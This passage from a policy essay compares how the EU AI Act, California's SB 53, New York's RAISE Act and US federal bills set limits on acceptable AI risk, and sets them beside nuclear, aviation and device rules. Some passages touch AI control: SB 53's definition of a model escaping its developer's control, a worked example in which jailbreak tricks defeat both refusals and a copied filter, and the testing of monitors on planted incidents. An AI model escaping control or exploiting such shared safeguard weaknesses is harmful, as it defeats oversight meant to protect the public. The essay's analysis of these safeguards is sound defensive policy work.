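The firmest duty concerns systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Under Article 14, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, however accurate the system is. If each person wrongly accepts one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly accept one in 100. National or EU law can waive the requirement for police and border control where it would be disproportionate, so some of the uses where a mistake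 could be most serious may be exempt.

Most of the other duties are looser. Article 15 mentions backup systems as one way to make a system robust, but doesn't require them. VDE, a German engineering association, reads Article 9 as setting no order of priority among controls. However, a supporting standard, EN 18228, uses the same order as European device law, starting with safe design.

A provider can also avoid all these duties by judging that its system is not high-risk. A system on the Act's list of high-risk uses is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets certain conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes this assessment itself, but it must document and register the decision, and authorities can ask to see it. The rules for the Boeing 737 MAX had a similar weakness, because the ban on single failures did not apply once Boeing had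 put the fault in a lower class.

### How much risk may remain?

Lawyers have disagreed about the word "acceptable" since the Commission first proposed the Act. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the original approach unworkable and recommended amendments to add reasonableness and a comparison of costs and benefits, along with guidance from regulators and a larger role for the people affected. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the term using established principles, including the British test of "as low as reasonably practicable".

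That test would give providers a point at which they could stop reducing risk, which the word "acceptable" alone does not. But it works best where a regulator can compare a design with recognised good practice, and AI has little of that so far. It also takes account of cost, so it might excuse a provider from a safeguard that Articles 10 to 15 require. The British test would therefore have to apply alongside those fixed duties and govern only the risk that remains after the provider has fulfilled them.

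### What applied in December 2026?

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It came into force on 27 July. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so Articles 9 to 15 did not yet bind anyone in December 2026.

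A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a type of AI system before the relevant date can also keep selling that type without meeting the new rules, as long as the design doesn't change. This avoids penalising companies for products already in production, but it also gives them a reason to sell a first unit early and leave the design alone, even where a significant change would make the system safer.

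According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, new bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. The bans cover systems built for this purpose, as well as systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. The bans therefore work partly as a design duty, though again "sufficiently" has no numeric definition.

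### How does the AI Act fit with device law?

A program that reads medical scans can fall under both the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation. The European Parliament wanted to put the AI requirements into laws for particular products, which would have given manufacturers one set of rules. MedTech Europe, an industry association, reports that the member states' governments preferred parallel requirements and got them. The law firm Gleiss Lutz explains that medical devices therefore remain directly subject to the AI Act.

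The European Union has created a way to reduce the overlap between the AI Act and product law. Where product law already gives equal or better protection, the Commission can limit particular requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and some later articles of the Act, provided overall protection does not fall. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. For example, it could accept a device manufacturer's existing risk management process but keep the Act's requirements on training data, which device law covers in less detail.

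Machinery is treated differently because the Omnibus moved it to the part of the Act where product law is the primary framework. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. Civil aviation was already in that group. Medical devices could follow, since the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device law the primary framework for them. In *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), Taylor Wessing expected the question to be settled mainly through the revision of device law.

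None of these changes sets the missing limit for manufacturers. A manufacturer will choose its own acceptable risk under device law and its own probabilistic thresholds under the AI Act, which also adds fixed duties.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

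The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or escaping its developer's or user's control.

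SB 53 defines the severity of a catastrophic risk precisely, but its only indication of probability is the phrase "foreseeable and material." One developer might consider a one-in-1,000 chance material and another might not. The definition also leaves out some large harms. For example, most of the added cybercrime that Anterola and colleagues estimated would consist of many smaller crimes directed by people. These would not count as a catastrophic risk unless a single incident met the law's conditions.

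A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe, among other things, the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and its protection of unreleased weights. Developers also have to publish a report with each new model, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These duties don't depend on how risky the developer thinks its model is.

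However, these are duties to write, disclose and keep promises, not to design a model in a certain way. A developer can comply by promising little and keeping its word, but it may face a penalty of up to $1 million if it promises three independent safeguards and provides two. That is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company large enough to be covered. The law makes commitments that used to be voluntary enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to make them vague. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

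The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, went further. It prohibited a developer from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. The bill expressed this limit on risk in words, and a court could have enforced it even against a company that had fully followed its own framework.

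Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended text, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the prohibition and follows California's definition and most of its duties. Compared with California's law, it shortens the usual deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million and adds an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Neither law now contains a limit or a fixed design duty, so neither is a paired rule.

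### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the July version required risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on the developer's size. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. It resembles the state laws but adds an important power to block a model.

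Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing. This would take the final decision on release away from the developer, as certification does for aircraft. But the system's strictness would depend on the test for approval, and Hashim and colleagues report no maximum risk that an applicant would have to stay within.

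The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, comes closest to combining limits and duties. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

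The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. The bounds could become a numeric limit, though on speed rather than risk, much like the thresholds for AI research that Anthropic uses and that Anterola and colleagues proposed. The oversight requirement could become an assurance duty, because a company would have to keep the human overseers even if it showed that its automated research was safe. Both outcomes depend on what the agency later decides.

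Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Models have gained major new abilities in as little as two months, so by then the standards might have to cover very different models. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, which would fill part of the gap.

The proposals and the existing rules differ most in who decides what is acceptable:

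| Instrument | Who decides whether the risk is acceptable | Firmest duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, though the AI Office can object | Protect weights against a defined attacker | Optional, but the duties behind it are enforceable |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, with outside review of some systems | Keep logs; have two people confirm some identifications | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
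| SB 53 | The developer | Follow its published framework | In force |
| RAISE Act | The developer | Follow its published framework | Starts in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, unless the government blocks the model | Undergo evaluation | Proposal |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator | Get approval before release | Proposal |
| SAFE AI Act | The government | Meet government standards; undergo government testing | Discussion draft |

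### Is the missing number restraint or a gap?

Lawmakers can defend leaving out a probability. Estimates of the harm from frontier models can vary by a factor of 80 or more, and a binding limit would reward developers for producing low estimates. The drafters of the Code recognised that evaluating and reducing these risks "remains an evolving challenge", and they let companies express estimates in words because many could not honestly give more precise ones. Regulators of older industries have made similar choices. The NRC had decades of experience with reactors and still left its health objectives out of Part 53.

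Critics argue that "acceptable" means little when the company selling the product defines it. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the American advocacy group ARI and other organisations asked Congress to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). They argued that neither the public nor lawmakers could see whether companies were following even their own commitments. That complaint is weaker in Europe, where the AI Office receives the companies' reports, and in California, where breaking a published framework is now illegal. But neither arrangement stops a company from choosing a lenient standard.

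Uncertainty about probabilities explains only some of the Code's gaps. A government doesn't need to know the chance of an epidemic to decide what level of biological ability in a model requires stronger safeguards, how often those safeguards may fail in a test, or whether a developer may rely on just one safeguard. The Code's security rules already require every signatory to be ready for an attack by ten professionals with €1 million, even though nobody knows how likely such an attack is on any particular company. The Code sets no comparable minimum for the safeguards that stop a model from helping an attacker.

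The AI Office could fill some of that gap case by case, by rejecting tiers or margins it considers too lenient. Its decisions would gradually amount to a standard. However, companies' full reports are confidential, and the Code requires them to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Europe could therefore end up with a working limit on AI risk that only developers and officials know.

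## How should a regulator join limits and duties in one rule for AI?

An AI rule with a public standard has to settle questions that regulators of waste, aircraft and medical devices have answered in different ways:

| | Radioactive waste | Aircraft systems | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the number? | The EPA | The FAA, in guidance | The manufacturer |
| What triggers the duty? | Building a repository that the NRC does not license | A failure that would be catastrophic | Selling a device, with extra duties for some types |
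| Can good numbers excuse it? | Usually not | No | Sometimes |
| Who checks? | The EPA | The FAA | In Europe, notified bodies, except for the lowest-risk devices |

In all three fields, an applicant's own analysis has been able to weaken a duty. DOE's performance assessment could satisfy the duty to avoid sites with natural resources, and Boeing's classification of MCAS kept it outside the ban on catastrophic single failures. An AI rule would have the same weakness if a developer's own tests decided whether any duties applied. The basic duties should therefore apply above a threshold that outsiders can measure, such as the amount of computation used in training. Tests of a model's abilities could then add duties but not remove them.

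### Four possible designs

A binding limit with fixed duties would work much like aircraft certification. The developer would have to show that the risk was below a set number and, for example, fit two safeguards that no single flaw could defeat. The rule would reject a fragile system with a low risk estimate, as well as a well-protected system that is still too dangerous. Its main weakness is that it relies on measuring risk. Estimates for frontier AI can span a factor of 100, so whether a system passes may depend on which figure in the range the regulator uses.

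A regulator could instead impose duties now and add a limit once measurement improves. Inspectors can already check access controls or test a filter by attacking it. Meanwhile, developers would publish risk estimates without having to meet a target, which would help show which methods work. But the regulator may never set the limit. Britain wanted an expert panel to clarify tolerable nuclear risk by June 2026, but *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that the risk definitions were more than 90 days late by the end of September. To guard against such delay, a law could require the regulator to propose a limit once, for example, independent teams' estimates agreed within a factor of ten for three successive models.

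The British scheme combines an upper limit on risk with a duty to keep reducing risk below it, so meeting the limit is never enough by itself. But deciding whether each further reduction is worth its cost again depends on the uncertain risk estimate.

The fourth design is a safety case that the regulator judges as a whole. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make: that a system cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the system can be trusted to behave well, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. This design suits new technology because the developer must explain the dangers of its own system and can propose safeguards that no rule anticipated.

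Its weakness is that the result depends heavily on the reviewer. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), which the British government commissioned, says regulators are often happy to call something "not good enough" without saying what would be. Companies then write more as a precaution. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) calls nuclear safety cases "excessively detailed" and wants short documents that operators write and understand themselves. In June 2026, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British nuclear sites, issued guidance to make safety cases "a practical tool" again, according to its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026).

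### How does the British scheme work?

The scheme grew out of a public inquiry into a proposed reactor, Sizewell B. According to HSE, the inquiry's head, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable nuclear risk so that the public and Parliament could respond. HSE published them in 1988, and *Reducing risks, protecting people* (HSE, 2001) extended the approach to other industries.

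HSE sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable regions. It allows an unacceptable risk only in exceptional cases, and expects companies to review tolerable risks periodically. Even in the lowest region, the legal duty to take reasonably practicable measures remains. HSE suggests these boundaries for deaths:

| Risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
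| Death of an individual worker | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in a million per year |
| Death of an individual member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in a million per year |
| One accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 per year | No figure |

The limit for large accidents came from a political decision about Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament had discussed the danger from industrial installations there, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after some improvements. HSE warns that the limit applies directly only to major industrial sites. No government has made a comparable public decision about an AI model, so the first AI limit would have much less support.

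The upper limits rarely determine what employers must do. In 1999/2000 about one British construction worker in 21,000 died at work, roughly a twentieth of the rate the limit allows. Most of the protection comes from the duties that apply below the limit. Employers must match good practice "irrespective of specific risk estimates", which is very close to an assurance duty. If good practice calls for a guard on a machine, for example, the employer must provide one however briefly anyone uses the machine.

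It would give less protection from AI, which has little established good practice. But HSE's procedure for uncertainty suits AI well. As the likelihood of an event becomes less certain, assessors give more weight to its consequences, and in the extreme case they assume the event will happen.

The nuclear industry shows how the lower boundary can become a target. ONR started from a risk of death of one in a million per year and an assumed 5% chance of death per sievert, a unit of radiation dose. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts, a year. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources, 130 times as much. ONR meant inspectors to use the figure to judge when further scrutiny would waste their time. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, inspectors and companies came to treat it as a goal.

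The Taskforce wanted regulators to presume that any risk below the lower boundary was as low as reasonably practicable, unless there were "strong and compelling reasons" to think otherwise. It also wanted to replace the gross disproportion test with one of ordinary proportion. The UK government kept the three regions and promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law. ONR (2026) has proposed renaming its numerical targets "risk indicators", in a revision it planned to finish in December 2026.

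The United States may drop its nearest equivalent. In mid-2026, the NRC proposed keeping its limits on radiation doses but removing the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (Frazin, 2026, *US moves to eliminate longtime radiation safety principle for nuclear power*). Supporters consider fixed limits less subjective. A radiation physicist told Brumfiel (2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*) that the word "reasonable" had created ambiguity. A critic warned that doses could rise "all the way up to regulatory limits" without any penalty. These complaints are compatible, because a vague duty causes arguments, but companies with no duty below the limit have no legal reason to do better than the limit.

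### One release, four verdicts

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that could help someone kill about 100 people in a chemical attack. Without safeguards, the model would raise the chance of such an attack by one in 100 per year, with a range from one in 1,000 to one in 10.

The developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added a filter built from a copy of the same model. Each safeguard stops nine in ten serious attempts. The developer assumes that the two fail independently and calculates that one attempt in 100 gets past both. It reports a yearly risk of one in 10,000, with a range from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000.

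In fact, tricks that get past the model's refusals often get past the filter too, because the filter is a copy of the model. Of every ten attempts that get past the refusals, four also get past the filter. The share of attempts that gets past both is 1/10 × 4/10, or one in 25, which makes the yearly risk one in 2,500.

Suppose the regulator borrows HSE's limit of one in 5,000 and sets a fixed duty to have two safeguards and show by testing that they rarely fail together. The developer could later replace the filter with an unrelated one that stops nine attempts in ten and fails independently of the other safeguard. The developer's original estimate would then be correct.

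| Design | Nobody has tested whether the safeguards fail together | A test reveals the shared weakness | The developer replaces the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding limit and fixed duties | Fails the duty | Fails both | Passes on the middle estimate, fails on the highest |
| Duties now, limit later | Fails the duty | Fails the duty | Passes |
| British scheme | Could pass | Fails the upper limit | Passes on the middle estimate if no further safeguard is reasonably practicable |
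| Safety case | Depends on whether the reviewer asks | Probably fails | Depends on the reviewer |

The designs differ most clearly in the case of the untested release. Under a fixed duty, the developer must prove that the safeguards are independent before its low risk estimate can count in its favor. Under the British scheme, the reported risk of one in 10,000 is below the upper limit, and AI has no settled good practice that would require an unrelated filter.

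A safety case might not reveal the problem either. Clymer and colleagues define one as an argument that the probability of catastrophe is below an acceptable threshold, and give 0.1% as an example. The flawed release would pass, since its probability over one year is 0.04%. They recommend lower thresholds for worse harms, but the reviewer would still have to notice the shared weakness to reject this release.

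After the developer replaces the filter, the British scheme may still require it to do more. Suppose the developer could check customers' identities for £1 million a year, which would remove nine tenths of the remaining risk. On the middle estimate, the checks would prevent 0.009 deaths a year, at about £110 million per death prevented. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the checks cost about 56 times their benefit. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, a company near the upper limit in nuclear practice can refuse a measure that costs ten times its benefit. By that standard, the developer could leave out the checks.

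The result would be similar anywhere below the limit. At the limit of one in 5,000, the expected toll is 0.02 deaths a year, worth £40,000. Even with the factor of ten, cost-benefit analysis could not require a safeguard costing more than £400,000 a year. The cost test therefore gives weak protection against rare disasters. HSE's procedure for very uncertain likelihoods would favour a £1 million safeguard, because that is a small price for making an attack that kills 100 people much harder.

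Duties alone have the opposite problem. If the risk without safeguards were really one in 10, the repaired release would still fulfil the duty, but the remaining risk would be one in 1,000, five times the limit.

The most practical rule today would probably impose fixed duties immediately and add a numeric risk limit that can block a release but never authorise one by itself. A middle estimate above the limit is good grounds for refusal, even if it is rough. This approach is less simple than waiting for better measurement, but it avoids approving a model that its own developer considers too dangerous.

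### What if a developer meets only half of the rule?

The rule should bar the general release of any AI system that exceeds the risk limit or fails to meet the design duties. Developers should not be able to make up for a missing safeguard with a very low risk estimate, or for a risk above the limit with extra safeguards.

The rule also has to specify which figure in a range of risk estimates is compared with the limit. If the middle estimate is above the limit, the regulator should refuse the release. If only the top of the range is above it, as with the repaired release, the regulator could allow access for vetted customers while auditors gather more evidence. Developers would still want to report narrow ranges, so the regulator should choose the experts who supply the uncertain inputs.

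Models already in use need different treatment, because people may depend on them. Under the ONR policy that the Taskforce describes, a nuclear site that exceeds an upper safety level can keep operating only if no improvement is reasonably practicable in the short term and the company has a clear plan to reduce the risk. An AI regulator could similarly let a model stay in use for a fixed period if the developer immediately disabled the dangerous function or restricted who could use it. If neither was possible, the developer would have to withdraw the model.

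Finally, developers should not be able to meet the limit by dividing up the risk. HSE often assesses risk to a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure, partly so that an employer can't make a dangerous job look safe by replacing its workers every few weeks. An AI developer could similarly sell one model as ten products and assign a tenth of the risk to each. The limit should therefore cover all copies and versions of a model together over a full year.

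### Can a developer use a different safeguard?

A developer should be able to depart from established good practice, or the rule will force new systems to copy old ones. In one case the Taskforce describes, inspectors assessing a Japanese-American reactor design objected to the position of its spent fuel pool. They cited as good practice a 30-centimetre lifting limit at Sizewell B, which is a different type of reactor. One proposed alternative needed a ramp 230 metres long. The regulator eventually accepted the original design, but only after considerable delay and expense.

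British health and safety law has a useful way to let companies choose how they comply. An Approved Code of Practice describes how to meet a legal duty. If prosecutors charge a company with breaking the law and show that it did not follow the relevant part of the code, a court can find the company at fault unless it proves that it complied in some other way.

An AI rule could work the same way if the regulator approved alternatives before release. In the worked example, a developer could replace the filter with human review if testers found that the reviewers stopped at least as many attacks and rarely failed on the same ones. The regulator should publish its reasons, leaving out details that would help attackers, and reconsider the approval when the model changes substantially.

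A developer who wants to replace a required safeguard should have to show that the alternative does the same job. A low estimate of overall risk should not be enough, because every duty would then become another way of applying the limit. Some duties, including the ban on relying on a single safeguard, should have no waiver.

### How can a regulator avoid counting a safeguard twice?

A developer that adds a filter to meet a design duty will also want to count it in the risk estimate, which is reasonable because the filter does reduce risk. But if the filter works less well than everyone thinks, the developer may breach both the duty and the risk limit without anyone noticing.

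A regulator that gave no credit for required safeguards would be too strict, because the estimate for the repaired release would go back to one in 100 and almost no capable model could pass. If it gave full credit, meeting the limit would depend on the safeguards the duties were supposed to back up.

A better method is to calculate the risk twice. The developer first counts every safeguard and compares the result with the normal limit of one in 5,000. It then removes the most effective safeguard and compares the result with a looser limit, say one in 500:

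| Release | All safeguards working | Most effective one removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated safeguards that each stop nine attempts in ten | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Passes |
| Two safeguards with the shared weakness | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 1,000 | Fails the normal limit |
| One filter that stops 999 attempts in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | Fails the looser limit |

The single filter has the lowest estimated risk but still fails the rule, because safety depends on it alone. The developer also has to base the calculation on measurements of how often the safeguards fail together. Without those measurements, the developer should have to assume that any attack that gets past one safeguard also gets past the other.

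### Who should audit?

The developer should pay for the audit, but the regulator should choose the auditor. Otherwise auditors who approve more releases may get more work.

Clymer and colleagues recommend reviewing a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. In the worked example, the people writing the risk case would have had a strong reason to look for an attack that defeated both safeguards. A second team adds expense, so a regulator might require a risk case only for the most capable models. Clymer and colleagues also recommend that auditors keep checking systems after release and revoke a certification if new evidence undermines it.

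An audit improves safety only if someone acts on its findings. HSE points out that frequent inspections of a part can make its chance of failure less uncertain, but don't reduce that chance unless someone fixes the problem. Auditors therefore need a quick way to get the regulator to order a change or suspend access.

The auditor should report on safety before anyone weighs it against other goals. The UK government plans to let the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) consider national security, the climate and economic growth in its decisions. An AI regulator might reasonably do the same, since a model could help doctors or scientists. But if the auditor also has to consider growth, readers of the audit can't tell whether the auditor found the risk low or merely worth taking.

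Finding enough skilled people may be the hardest part. In World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026), the Environment Agency, which regulates the environmental effects of nuclear sites in England, calls the supply of nuclear expertise "critical" to its reforms. An AI regulator would have to recruit many of its experts from the companies it audits, or compete with those companies to hire them. It would need a waiting period before former employees could audit their old employer.

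### How should duties change or end?

For example, the law could require developers to detect dangerous use, while guidance covers how to choose and test monitors. HSE already checks whether its standards of good practice are out of date, because better knowledge or technology may justify higher standards.

Britain's nuclear experience shows that duties can also become stricter without a good reason. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, regulators and companies often treat the safety features of the latest plant as the minimum for the next one. In 2006, the predecessor of the Office for Nuclear Regulation lowered some radiation targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the danger had not changed much. An AI regulator could do the same by making each developer's newest safeguard compulsory for everyone. It should have to explain which danger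 a stricter duty addresses and why the existing duty is inadequate.

Guidance on methods that depend on how current models work could expire after two years unless the regulator renewed it. Before developers switched to a new monitoring method, the regulator would test it alongside the old one on planted incidents. Developers could switch if the new method caught at least as many incidents, including the kinds the old one caught. The legal duty would remain after the guidance expired, even if no replacement existed.

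Good grounds for ending a duty would be that the danger no longer exists, that another safeguard now does the same job, or that tests show the required measure does not work. A long period without accidents should not be enough, because the duty may have prevented them. A low risk estimate should not be enough either.

### Would such a rule cost too much?

The nuclear industry provides good evidence that safety rules can waste money. In one of the Taskforce's examples, a reactor designer added expensive filters to two ventilation systems during a British design review. The filters reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. In another, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months by arguing for less demanding earthquake protection at a new facility.

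According to a summary in nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex dispute the wider case for loosening Britain's nuclear rules. They argue that the government has relied on assumptions, played down safety risks and never compared nuclear power with cheaper, faster alternatives. Their criticism is fair as applied to a policy that aims to build more reactors, but it does not show that the expensive filters were worthwhile.

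The filters are stronger evidence against an open-ended duty to reduce risk than against fixed duties. The designer kept reducing an exposure that was already very small, partly because nobody had made clear when to stop. A duty to have two independent safeguards has a clearer end point. It can still be wasteful for a particular model, but the developer can estimate the cost before training.

Fixed costs are a bigger problem for small companies. A safeguard that costs £1 million a year takes 0.2% of the revenue of a company that earns £500 million, but 20% for one that earns £5 million. The regulator could apply the expensive duties only to highly capable models, and provide shared test facilities for small developers that build one. Exempting small companies completely would be a mistake, because their models could be just as dangerous.

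Delay can also harm people, because a model that the regulator holds back for six months might have helped researchers find a drug. The people who would have benefited are harder to identify than the victims of an accident. The Taskforce wants regulators to consider whether a safety measure would prevent a desirable activity. An AI regulator could do this when deciding whether to require safeguards beyond the minimum. It could also let hospitals and laboratories use a model before the public can. Those users would still need the basic protections, since someone could steal the model from them or misuse their access.
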